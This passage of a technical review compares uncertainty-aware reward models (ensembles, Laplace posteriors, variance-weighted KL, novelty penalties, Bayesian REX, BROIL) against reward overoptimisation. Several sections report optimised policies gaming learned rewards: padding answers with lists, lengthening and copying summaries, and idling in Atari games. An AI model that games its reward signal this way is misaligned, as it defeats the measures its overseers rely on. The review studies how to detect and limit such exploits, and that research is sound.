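Pan and colleagues tested whether predictions were more accurate where the reported uncertainty was low. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and computed the mean squared error of the predicted ratings:

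| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

UARM has the lowest error on all three data sets, but the methods make different predictions, so the table does not isolate the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Part of the improvement can also come from selecting responses that are easy to rate. On HelpSteer, dropout's error is 28% lower than the random half's, yet its predictions explain almost the same share of the variance in ratings (0.369 versus 0.357). Dropout had mostly selected responses whose ratings varied less.

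### Optimised responses, single labels and rare errors

None of these tests compares uncertainty with error on responses that an optimiser had selected for their high scores. *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates in isolation. UARM's guarantee does not hold for optimised responses, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration data, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable. Selection alone can also make them unreliable. A 90% interval misses one rating in ten, and if half of the misses are overestimates, a batch of 100 ordinary responses contains about five whose true rating lies below the interval. Best-of-100 selection favours those five because their scores are too high.

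Having only one label per pair is another obstacle, because one label cannot show whether a predicted preference of 70% was right. Calibration measures therefore have to average over many pairs, which can hide errors. The confident-false rate has a related weakness. If 70% of annotators prefer response A, a model that confidently favours A is right about the majority but counts as wrong whenever the recorded label came from the other 30%. Collecting 50 labels per pair would estimate a preference near 70% with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Gleave and Irving's oracle supplies exact probabilities without extra labels, but it is itself a reward model, so any mistake it shares with the ensemble does not count as an error.

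The extreme tail is also untested. The correlations cover all pairs, the calibration errors average over them, and the UARM comparison keeps only the half of the responses each method is most certain about. To check a 1% quantile directly, researchers would need to count how often true rewards fall below it. In 1,000 responses they would expect ten cases, give or take three, so they could barely distinguish a correct quantile from one with an expected count of 15. Checking CVaR would also require ratings that separate poor responses from disastrous ones.

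## What happens when a language model is optimised against pessimistic rewards

A direct way to test an uncertainty estimate is to optimise a policy against the pessimistic reward and see whether the true reward keeps rising. Most such experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used language models that are tiny by current standards, so their exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

### Five reward models and a synthetic judge

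Coste and colleagues published the first systematic test of reward ensembles in 2023. Their policy was an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then flipped a quarter of these labels. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same labels with only the seed changed. Most experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters.

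For best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With flipped labels, selecting responses by the ensemble's mean led to overoptimisation, while selecting by its minimum or by the mean minus half the variance did not. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model when labels were flipped, and up to about 30% higher when they were not.

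A comparison by prompt suggests that most of the improvement over single reward models came from averaging. Responses selected by the ensemble's mean beat those selected by single reward models 57.8% of the time. Using the minimum raised this only to 58.3%, and using the variance penalty raised it to 58.2%. The variance penalty added more to the mean's win rate when the reward models were smaller (3.6 points) or larger (1.5 points).

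Pessimism made more difference in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF at the time. With both the smallest and the largest reward models, the variance penalty's win rate over single reward models was 7 to 8 points higher than the mean's. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty eliminated overoptimisation on its own, but each did when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which made its final gold score much lower. The pessimistic rules remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

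The variance penalty kept the policy among responses on which the five reward models agreed. When the policy maximised the ensemble's mean reward, the variance on its responses grew to about two and a half times its initial level. With the penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

A fourth ensemble member noticeably improved results, but a fifth added little. The benefit more likely came from cancelling errors specific to one random seed, for which a few members were enough, than from capturing rare reward functions in the tail. If it had come from the tail, more members should have kept helping, because five draws usually miss a mode with 5% probability. Validation loss did not predict which single models had seed-specific errors. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

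### Twenty-five reward models and human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in the same year. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue, had human preference labels. In the third, the policy had to write news summaries consistent with the source article.

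The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data, but their scores diverged on responses selected using one of them. With the largest models, the best of 64 Reddit summaries scored 2.21 points above an average summary under the reward model used to select it. The gain was 1.96 points under reward models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 under those from other pretraining runs. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore reveal less than half of the discrepancy revealed by varying the pretraining seed.

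The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and compared four ways of combining their scores. The table shows how often the best-of-$n$ response beat one from the unoptimised policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same data. It covers only the ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds, and $n$ is 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
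|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

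Every ensemble beat the single models. In five of the six settings, the mean was the best way to combine the ensemble's scores and the minimum was the worst. The exception was the smallest model size on summaries, where pessimism helped slightly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that variance between ensemble members is a bigger problem in that setting.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and overoptimisation became visible. The next table gives the larger reward model's score for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models. A lower KL coefficient lets the policy move further.

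| KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

All five columns decline between the last two rows, so no ensemble prevented overoptimisation. Varying the pretraining seed limited it far better than varying the fine-tuning seed. Subtracting the standard deviation helped the fine-tuning-seed ensemble at the lowest KL coefficient, but it roughly halved the pretraining-seed ensemble's score. The researchers report no variation between runs for these figures, so part of that difference may be due to chance. They did not test the minimum in reinforcement learning.

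Larger reward models appeared to do better. With different pretraining seeds, the evaluator's score fell only when the smallest reward models were used in training. But this evaluator had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and might share their mistakes, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model from Google, to compare responses. Its judgements still favoured ensembles over single models, but revealed more overoptimisation than the trained evaluator's scores did.

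#### Exploits that the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what the optimised policies wrote. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean reward, about 50% of the policy's responses contained one. The same happened with three of the five members individually, so most of the reward models rewarded lists even though the data gave no clear reason to.

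Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and optimisation exaggerated both far beyond anything in the data. In the news task, policies trained on every member wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A short, vague summary is unlikely to contradict its source, so all the members could reward this strategy.

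These observations come from ensembles that averaged their scores. Taking the minimum score instead might have limited the lists, because two of the members did not push their policies as far towards lists. It could have done little about longer Reddit summaries, which every member rewarded. All the members had learned or extrapolated that error from the same comparisons.

### Why the two studies disagree

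The type of ensemble does not explain why the two studies' results differ. Coste and colleagues reported greater success even though they varied only the fine-tuning seed, which produced the weaker ensembles in the other study.

The source of the labels is a better explanation. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the flips favoured no particular style of response. Reward models that overfit such noise are likely to make different errors when trained from different random seeds. But human labels contain consistent tendencies, such as the mild preference for longer summaries. Every ensemble member learns these tendencies and may extrapolate them too far.

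The two studies also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues scored policies with a gold model, so if that model overrated lists, a policy that filled its answers with lists would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues could detect this problem because they counted features of the text and used a judge from outside the preference data.

Differences in training may also have contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at a fixed KL coefficient. They point out that Coste and colleagues instead tracked scores during training, when the policy may not yet have reached the highest reward available at a given KL divergence. The stable 10,000-step runs are some evidence against this explanation.

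The two studies largely agree, where their tests overlap, that ensembles beat single reward models and that reinforcement learning still needs a KL penalty. Coste and colleagues showed that a small ensemble can remove errors that vary with the random seed. The errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found matter more in practice, because developers train reward models on labels from people or AI judges, who have their own labelling habits.

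### A Laplace posterior in best-of-n

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested whether a Gaussian posterior around one trained reward model could provide the spread that otherwise comes from training with different seeds. They followed the design of Coste and colleagues closely, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter model with Laplace-LoRA.

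With the ordinary score, the gold reward eventually fell as $n$ grew. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance reduced this overoptimisation. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better at lower KL divergence. The penalty also grew with $n$, so the posterior assigned more uncertainty to the responses selected at larger $n$. An ensemble clearly beat the single model without a penalty, and applying Laplace-LoRA to every member improved it further.

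A standard-deviation penalty on a Gaussian posterior is equivalent to CVaR, so this experiment is the closest one discussed here to a test of CVaR on an explicit posterior. However, the researchers tried a range of multipliers, and a well-chosen multiplier can compensate for standard deviations that are too large or too small. The gold model again supplied the labels, so the experiment did not include consistent human biases. The paper's conclusion also mentions gains in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but its results section covers only best-of-n.

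Zhang and colleagues' adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), which lets an adversary choose the last-layer weights for a whole policy, also takes less compute than an ensemble. They report that it reduced overoptimisation on a dialogue task and a summarisation task. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such worst-case methods cover only the uncertainty from having finitely many comparisons, and leave out uncertainty about the features the network learned in pretraining. This omission seems serious, since ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds disagreed more than twice as much as those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed.

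### Letting uncertainty set the KL penalty

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, use the variance in a different place. They leave the reward unchanged and make it more expensive for the policy to change the probability of an uncertain response:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[s^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

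They give the solution as $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(\gamma s^2)}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the constraint, and compare the exponent to the Sharpe ratio, a measure of an investment's return relative to its risk. This formula cannot be exact when the variance differs between responses. Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, but it does change the formula's answer. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives

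$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - c(x)}{\gamma\, s^2(x,y)} - 1\right),$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. If the variance of one response becomes very large, its probability approaches $1/e$, or 37%, of its starting value, whatever its estimated reward. The method therefore restrains an uncertain exploit but does not eliminate one that the starting policy already produces. Subtracting a penalty from the reward could reduce its probability almost to zero.

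#### The argument that it lowers risk

Banerjee and Gopalan prove that their approach lowers the chance that the final policy is worse than the starting one. In the proof, they replace the KL divergence with a squared distance and assume that each estimated reward equals the true reward $r^*$ plus independent Gaussian noise of known variance $s^2$.

The reason is easiest to see without the limits on probabilities. The ordinary method then changes each response's probability in proportion to its estimated reward, while the cautious method also divides by the variance. In both cases the true gain has a Gaussian distribution, so the chance of a loss depends on the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation:

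$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum r^{*2}}{\sqrt{\sum s^2 r^{*2}}}}_{\text{ordinary}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\sum \frac{r^{*2}}{s^2}}}_{\text{cautious}}.$$

The inequality is an instance of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and its two sides are equal when all the variances are the same. In a simulation with three possible responses, taking the variances into account reduced the chance of a loss from 39% to 0.15%.

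The assumptions exclude the errors that matter most in practice. If a reward model overrates all long answers, its errors are not independent across responses. If every model in the ensemble overrates them, the reported variances are also too small.

#### Results from repeated training runs

In the 2024 experiment, the reward model had ten linear heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter language model. The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which continued short fragments of film reviews by up to ten tokens. The researchers trained 40 policies with each method and matched the two sets for KL divergence. A reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter language model scored the results.

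The starting policy scored 0.19. Ordinary PPO raised the average to 0.34, with a variance of 0.06 across the 40 policies. The variance-aware method had a variance of only 0.012, but it raised the average to just 0.22, a fifth of PPO's gain. If the scores were Gaussian, 39% of the variance-aware policies would score below the starting policy, compared with 27% of the ordinary PPO policies. Under the same assumption, large failures would be rarer with the variance-aware method, and the worst tenth of its policies would average 0.03, compared with −0.09 for ordinary PPO.

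A 2025 follow-up, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, had more favourable results. It trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method and used the mean of the ten heads as the reward. The average scores were 0.34 for the variance-aware method and 0.31 for ordinary PPO, which is not a statistically significant difference. The variance-aware method reduced the variance from 0.076 to 0.012 and the share of policies that scored below the starting policy from 29% to 5%.

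The follow-up also tested six pairings of newer policies and judges. Each judge was a language model prompted to give an interval for the aesthetic value of each text. The training reward was a random number from that interval, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. Variance weighting reduced the risk of falling below the starting policy in all six pairings, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in one of the weakest. But the training reward was correct on average by construction, so it had no systematic error for an optimiser to exploit.

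The benefit depended on how much the uncertainty varied between responses. When the researchers narrowed the scoring range from 1–100 to 1–10, the uncertainties became more alike, and the ordinary method's variance fell from 4.5 to 1.8 times that of the cautious method. An approximate posterior that gives nearly the same spread for every response would therefore be of little use to this method, even if that spread were correct on average.

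### Penalising unfamiliar responses without a posterior

A penalty can also come from a measure of how unusual a response is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt an idea from exploration in reinforcement learning, where agents receive a bonus for visiting states that a predictor network finds hard to predict. They turn the bonus into a deduction:

1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy to a set of training prompts. No preference labels are necessary.
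2. Train a small network to predict the features that a frozen reward model computes for those responses.
3. For each new response, measure the squared error of the prediction. It should be small for familiar responses and large for unusual ones.
4. Put the reward and the error on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the error from the reward, and return the response with the highest result.

The extra computation per response is about as much as the reward model itself needs. In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter language model answered reasoning questions, and the true reward was whether the selected answer was correct. The predictor was trained only on prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, but was also tested on harder problems from MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, which covers many kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the peak accuracy over all values of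 $n$, then the accuracy at $n = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline, and combining it with the reward model worked best. On the other two collections, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it with the penalty. On BIG-Bench Hard, using the reward model made results worse, and choosing the most typical response was safer.

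Like the detectors of unfamiliar images, the method measures how unusual an answer is, not how uncertain its reward is. Part of the gain probably came from enforcing a format. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect answer first among 1,000, although it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Wrongly formatted answers may also explain much of the collapse to 1.7% accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, because guessing would score higher than that on its many multiple-choice questions.

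The same prediction error can also mean different things for different predictor networks. Larger predictors roughly halved the error on ordinary responses but gave slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K (78% to 80% at the largest $n$, compared with 81% to 82%). Yu and colleagues explain that a better predictor also learns to predict the features of unusual responses. The choice of features affected accuracy more. When the predictor was trained to match a random network instead of the reward model, the best accuracy at $n = 512$ was 74.9%, compared with 81.0%.

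#### What the theory explains

Yu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified case. Responses are Gaussian feature vectors, and the true and learned rewards are both linear. The two rewards agree on a small set of familiar features, and the true reward ignores all the others. In this case, the expected true reward of the best-of-n response is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, r)}{\mathrm{SD}(r)}\,M_n,$$

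where $M_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard Gaussian draws, roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$. If the familiar and unfamiliar features contribute equally and independently to the learned reward, best-of-n achieves 71% of the best possible true reward. A penalty that screens out the unfamiliar features can recover nearly all of the rest.

The theorem explains why screening improves selection, but not why accuracy rises and then falls as $n$ grows. Only $M_n$ depends on $n$, so under the formula the true reward either keeps rising or keeps falling. The theorem also assumes that the learned reward is exactly right on familiar features. Lists could be familiar to the predictor, since the starting policy already writes them in 8% of its answers, and an ensemble that overrates lists would then violate this assumption.

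### When more caution helped

The experiments differ too much to compare their effect sizes, but each allows a comparison between a less cautious choice and a more cautious one.

| Experiment | Less cautious | More cautious | Effect of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, best-of-n, flipped labels | Mean: overoptimisation | Minimum: none | Helped |
| Coste and colleagues, PPO, smallest reward models | Mean: wins 50.8% | Minimum: wins 57.9% | Helped |
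| Eisenstein and colleagues, best-of-n, smallest models on summaries | Mean: wins 72.1% | Minimum: wins 72.7% | Helped slightly |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, best-of-n, other five settings | Mean | Minimum: wins 0.9 to 2.4 points less often | Hurt |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, dialogue, fine-tuning seeds, KL coefficient 0.025 | Mean: scores 0.04 | Minus standard deviation: 0.24 | Helped |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, dialogue, pretraining seeds, KL coefficient 0.025 | Mean: scores 1.22 | Minus standard deviation: 0.64 | Hurt |
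| Yang and colleagues, best-of-n | No penalty | Laplace penalty | Helped |
| Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024 | Ordinary PPO: mean 0.34, variance 0.06 | Variance-aware: 0.22 and 0.012 | Lower average, less spread |
| *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, GPT-2 | Ordinary PPO: 29% below start | Variance-aware: 5% | Helped |
| Yu and colleagues, GSM8K | Reward with penalty: 81.1% | Penalty alone: 80.3% | Hurt slightly |
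| Yu and colleagues, BIG-Bench Hard | Reward with penalty: 11.0% | Penalty alone: 22.1% | Helped |

Pessimism helped most when the individual reward models were poor, because they were small, had been trained on flipped labels or faced unfamiliar tasks. It tended to hurt when averaging over a diverse ensemble had already removed much of the error. Members of such an ensemble may also disagree about good but unusual responses, in which case penalising disagreement discards real improvements.

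None of the experiments computed CVaR at several tail fractions from the same posterior, which would be the most direct test of putting more weight on the tail. Most rows compare two different rules instead. Coste and colleagues came closer by varying the weight on the variance. Most reasonable values worked about equally well, so their results give little reason to think that the exact degree of caution mattered in that setting.

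*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026) adds only weak evidence against caution. The study used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter language model at three settings of the coefficient that keeps a policy near its reference, then optimised each version against the mean of three reward models. Its measure of reward hacking rose with the coefficient, from 31 to 43 to 146. However, the final optimisation used no pessimistic reward, and its KL penalty also varied with the coefficient. The trend could also be chance, since three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. The proposed explanation is that the more conservative policies first lose randomness, but all three had nearly identical entropy before the final stage.

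The resources needed for training also limit the use of ensembles. Yu and colleagues write that organisations typically train only one reward model per domain, because a good one requires resources similar to those for a base language model. Varying the pretraining seed, which gave the best protection in the 2023 experiments, requires even more. A developer with a single reward model can still use a last-layer posterior, Laplace-LoRA or a penalty for unfamiliar features. However, none of these has yet been tested in the way that exposed the failure of ensembles, where the reward model learns a consistent bias from human labels and the researchers inspect what the optimised policy writes.

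## Posteriors over rewards in control and robotics

Robotics researchers have sampled reward functions from posteriors since 2007, mostly in small simulated worlds and video games. A reward function in these settings may have only two or three unknown weights, so MCMC can come close to the exact posterior. Researchers can also measure a policy's actual performance using the simulator or the game score.

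### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations of a task and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Many reward functions usually would, so the Bayesian version by Ramachandran and Amir gives each one a probability. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}.$$

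Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total future reward under reward function $R$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable demonstrator. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 10$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 50$. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all demonstrated actions, and MCMC samples reward functions from the resulting posterior.

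Each proposed reward function has its own $Q_R$, so the algorithm has to solve the control problem again at every step. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that one sample for an Atari video game takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor.

In small problems, the assumption about the demonstrator matters more than the sampling. The same researchers tested the method on 100 random six-by-six grids whose rewards depended on four features. With 20 optimal demonstrations, the resulting policy fell short of the best possible reward by 0.009 on average. With 20 random walks, the average shortfall was 3.08, and with 30 it was 3.16. The likelihood assumes that demonstrations are nearly optimal, so adding more random walks does not help. Only four weights had to be sampled, so the shortfall probably came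 from misspecification rather than approximation error. When the researchers ranked the 20 random walks and used a Bradley-Terry likelihood for the rankings, the shortfall dropped to 0.006.

### Bayesian REX and policies that exploit the reward

Their method for larger problems, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), also learns from rankings:

1. Train a network on 12 mediocre demonstrations of a game so that it summarises each short series of frames in 64 features. The training tasks include predicting the next state, inferring which action connects two states and predicting which demonstration ranks higher.
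2. Freeze the network and add up the features over each demonstration.
3. Run MCMC over the 64 weights of a linear head, using the 66 possible comparisons between the demonstrations.
4. Add up the features over several runs of any policy of interest, and multiply the average total by each sampled set of weights. The results form a posterior distribution over the policy's total reward.

Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

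Brown and colleagues used the 5th percentile of this distribution (VaR at $q = 0.05$) as a lower bound on a policy's reward. They tested it on a simple exploit, a policy that does nothing. Better demonstrations tended to last longer, so a learned reward may be slightly positive at every step. The policy can then collect reward for as long as the game lasts, almost 100,000 steps in some games. The table compares this policy with the best of four policies saved at different stages of training on the true score.

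| Game | Policy | Posterior mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Best of four | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Do nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best of four | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Optimised against the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

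In Beam Rider, the posterior mean favoured doing nothing, but the lower bound did not. In Seaquest, the lower bound for doing nothing was 33 times that of the best trained policy. The posterior mean per step is about 0.025 for both policies, so the learned reward mostly measures how long the game lasts, which explains the difference.

In Breakout, the lower bound ranked doing nothing below three of the four trained policies. But it gave by far the lowest value to the policy with the highest true score, 401 points. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so that policy's play looked very unfamiliar, and a cautious rule would have rejected the policy.

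A few new labels corrected both failures. After the researchers ranked one stretch of doing nothing in Seaquest, its lower bound fell to −578. In Breakout, they ranked one game from the optimised policy and one from the idle policy, and the lower bounds became 289 and −13.5 respectively. This remedy requires someone to notice the exploit first.

A different test in Beam Rider shows that optimising a policy against a learned reward can make such a bound misleading. Over 2,000 steps, a policy optimised against the most probable learned reward had a lower bound of 38.1 and a true score of 649. A policy trained on the true score had a lower bound of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135. The tail of the posterior therefore ranked the two policies in the wrong order.

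Part of the difficulty is specific to control. Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step of a game favours longer games, whereas adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change which one is best. In Space Invaders, a human player who hid and never fired scored 0 and had a lower bound of 39.0. A player who shot at only some of the aliens scored 315 but died sooner, and had a lower bound of 25.9. When the researchers counted only the first 600 steps of each game, the bounds were in the right order, at 13.8 for the player who hid and 15.0 for the player who fired.

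#### The same test with an ensemble and dropout

The researchers repeated the test with an ensemble of five separately trained networks and with dropout on the last layer. In all five games, the ensemble's lower bound for doing nothing was below its lower bounds for the four trained policies. Its average was also lower, so detecting this exploit did not require the tail. The ensemble's lower bounds were otherwise a poor guide to how well policies scored. In Beam Rider, the bound was −304 for a policy that scored 2,665 and −120 for one that scored 454.

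Dropout did worst. In three of the five games, it gave doing nothing a higher lower bound than any of the four trained policies.

MCMC was therefore not the best method at every task, even though it samples the weights almost exactly. It missed the Seaquest exploit, perhaps because all its samples share one set of features, while each network in the ensemble learned its own. But the ensemble's reward was a poor training target. In Seaquest, policies optimised against it scored 0, while those optimised against Bayesian REX's rewards scored more than 600.

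### Optimising a policy for the tail

Finding a good policy is harder than ranking finished ones. Brown and colleagues find policies with Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), which maximises a mixture of expected reward, with weight $w$, and CVaR. For problems with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, they write this maximisation as a linear programme.

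Instead of the policy itself, the programme searches over $u(s,a)$, the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The policy's total reward under a sampled reward function $R_i$ is then $R_i\cdot u$, the sum of $R_i(s,a)\,u(s,a)$, which is linear in $u$. With $N$ equally likely samples, the objective is

$$\max_{u,\,t,\,z}\;\; \frac{w}{N}\sum_{i} R_i\cdot u \;+\; (1-w)\Big(t-\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i} z_i\Big),$$

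where $z_i \ge t - R_i\cdot u$ and $z_i \ge 0$, so that $z_i$ is the shortfall below the threshold $t$ under reward function $i$. A further constraint keeps the visits consistent with the environment:

$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s,a), \qquad u \ge 0.$$

Visits to a state are starts there, which have probability $p_0$, plus arrivals from other states. Dividing $u(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ there. Since each $R_i$ applies to all states at once, the caution applies to the whole policy. A laptop can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

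In one example, a factory has to decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Replacement is expensive, while the cost of waiting is low on average but could be very high. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set $q = 0.01$. The policy that maximised mean reward never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and chose at random whether to replace those of machines of intermediate age. Randomising makes sense because it limits the loss whether the cost of waiting turns out to be low or high.

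#### What the baseline changes

BROIL can also apply CVaR to the difference between the policy's reward and the demonstrator's. In a grid of white and red cells, it received a demonstration that crossed only white cells, so the penalty for crossing red cells remained uncertain. The most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell when BROIL applied CVaR to the policy's reward alone, but avoided red cells altogether when BROIL used the difference.

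A simplified version with two equally likely reward functions shows how this can happen. Suppose the demonstrator crossed six white cells, and the policy can take either a route of eight white cells or a shortcut of two white cells and one red cell.

| Route | White −1, red −1.5 | White −0.2, red −3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | −8 | −1.6 | −8 |
| Shortcut | −3.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| Long, minus demonstration | −2 | −0.4 | −2 |
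| Shortcut, minus demonstration | 2.5 | −2.2 | −2.2 |

Without the baseline, the main risk is that every cell carries a large penalty, which favours the shorter route. Subtracting the demonstrator's reward removes most of that risk, because the demonstrator also incurred penalties on white cells. The remaining risk comes from the red cells.

BROIL had a higher mean and CVaR than two earlier methods on the grid. However, the researchers calculated both from the same sampled reward functions that the linear programme had used, so the comparison confirms that the optimisation works but cannot show whether the posterior is right.

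### Policy gradients and a true reward

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended BROIL to continuous movements and unknown environments. At each training step, their algorithm runs the current policy and computes its total reward $v_i$ under every sampled reward function. It then finds the threshold $t$ that maximises the CVaR formula and changes the policy in the direction

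$$\sum_i p_i\Big(w+\frac{1-w}{q}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i\le t]\Big)\nabla v_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of reward function $i$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for reward functions in the tail and 0 otherwise. Extra reward functions cost computation, but they do not require more runs in the environment.

The researchers chose the features by hand and used Bayesian REX to obtain the posterior. They kept only 20 samples, so at $q = 0.05$ the CVaR is the reward under the worst one. With $w = 0.8$, that reward function has a weight of 4.8 in the gradient and each of the others has 0.8. This is a very coarse estimate of the tail, but that matters less with two or three features than it would with thousands.

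The main tests used two simulated robots. TrashBot collects rubbish on a white floor with a grey border. It had three features (being on white, being on grey and picking up rubbish) and three human comparisons. Reacher, a two-jointed arm that must touch a target, had two features and five comparisons. During the test, a region that none of its demonstrations had entered sometimes lay in the arm's way. The table compares policies trained on the posterior mean with policies trained on the mixture.

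| Task and measure | Posterior mean | Mixture with CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| TrashBot, pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot, steps on grey | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher, steps in the unfamiliar region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Reacher, steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

In a third test, the video game Boxing, the mixture scored 23.9 points, and none of the five other methods averaged more than 1.7.

In TrashBot, the posterior mean gave about as much weight to being on white as to picking up rubbish, so a robot could earn reward by wandering around. Some of the 20 reward functions gave white a negative weight. Under those functions, only picking up rubbish earned reward, so the cautious policy had to do it.

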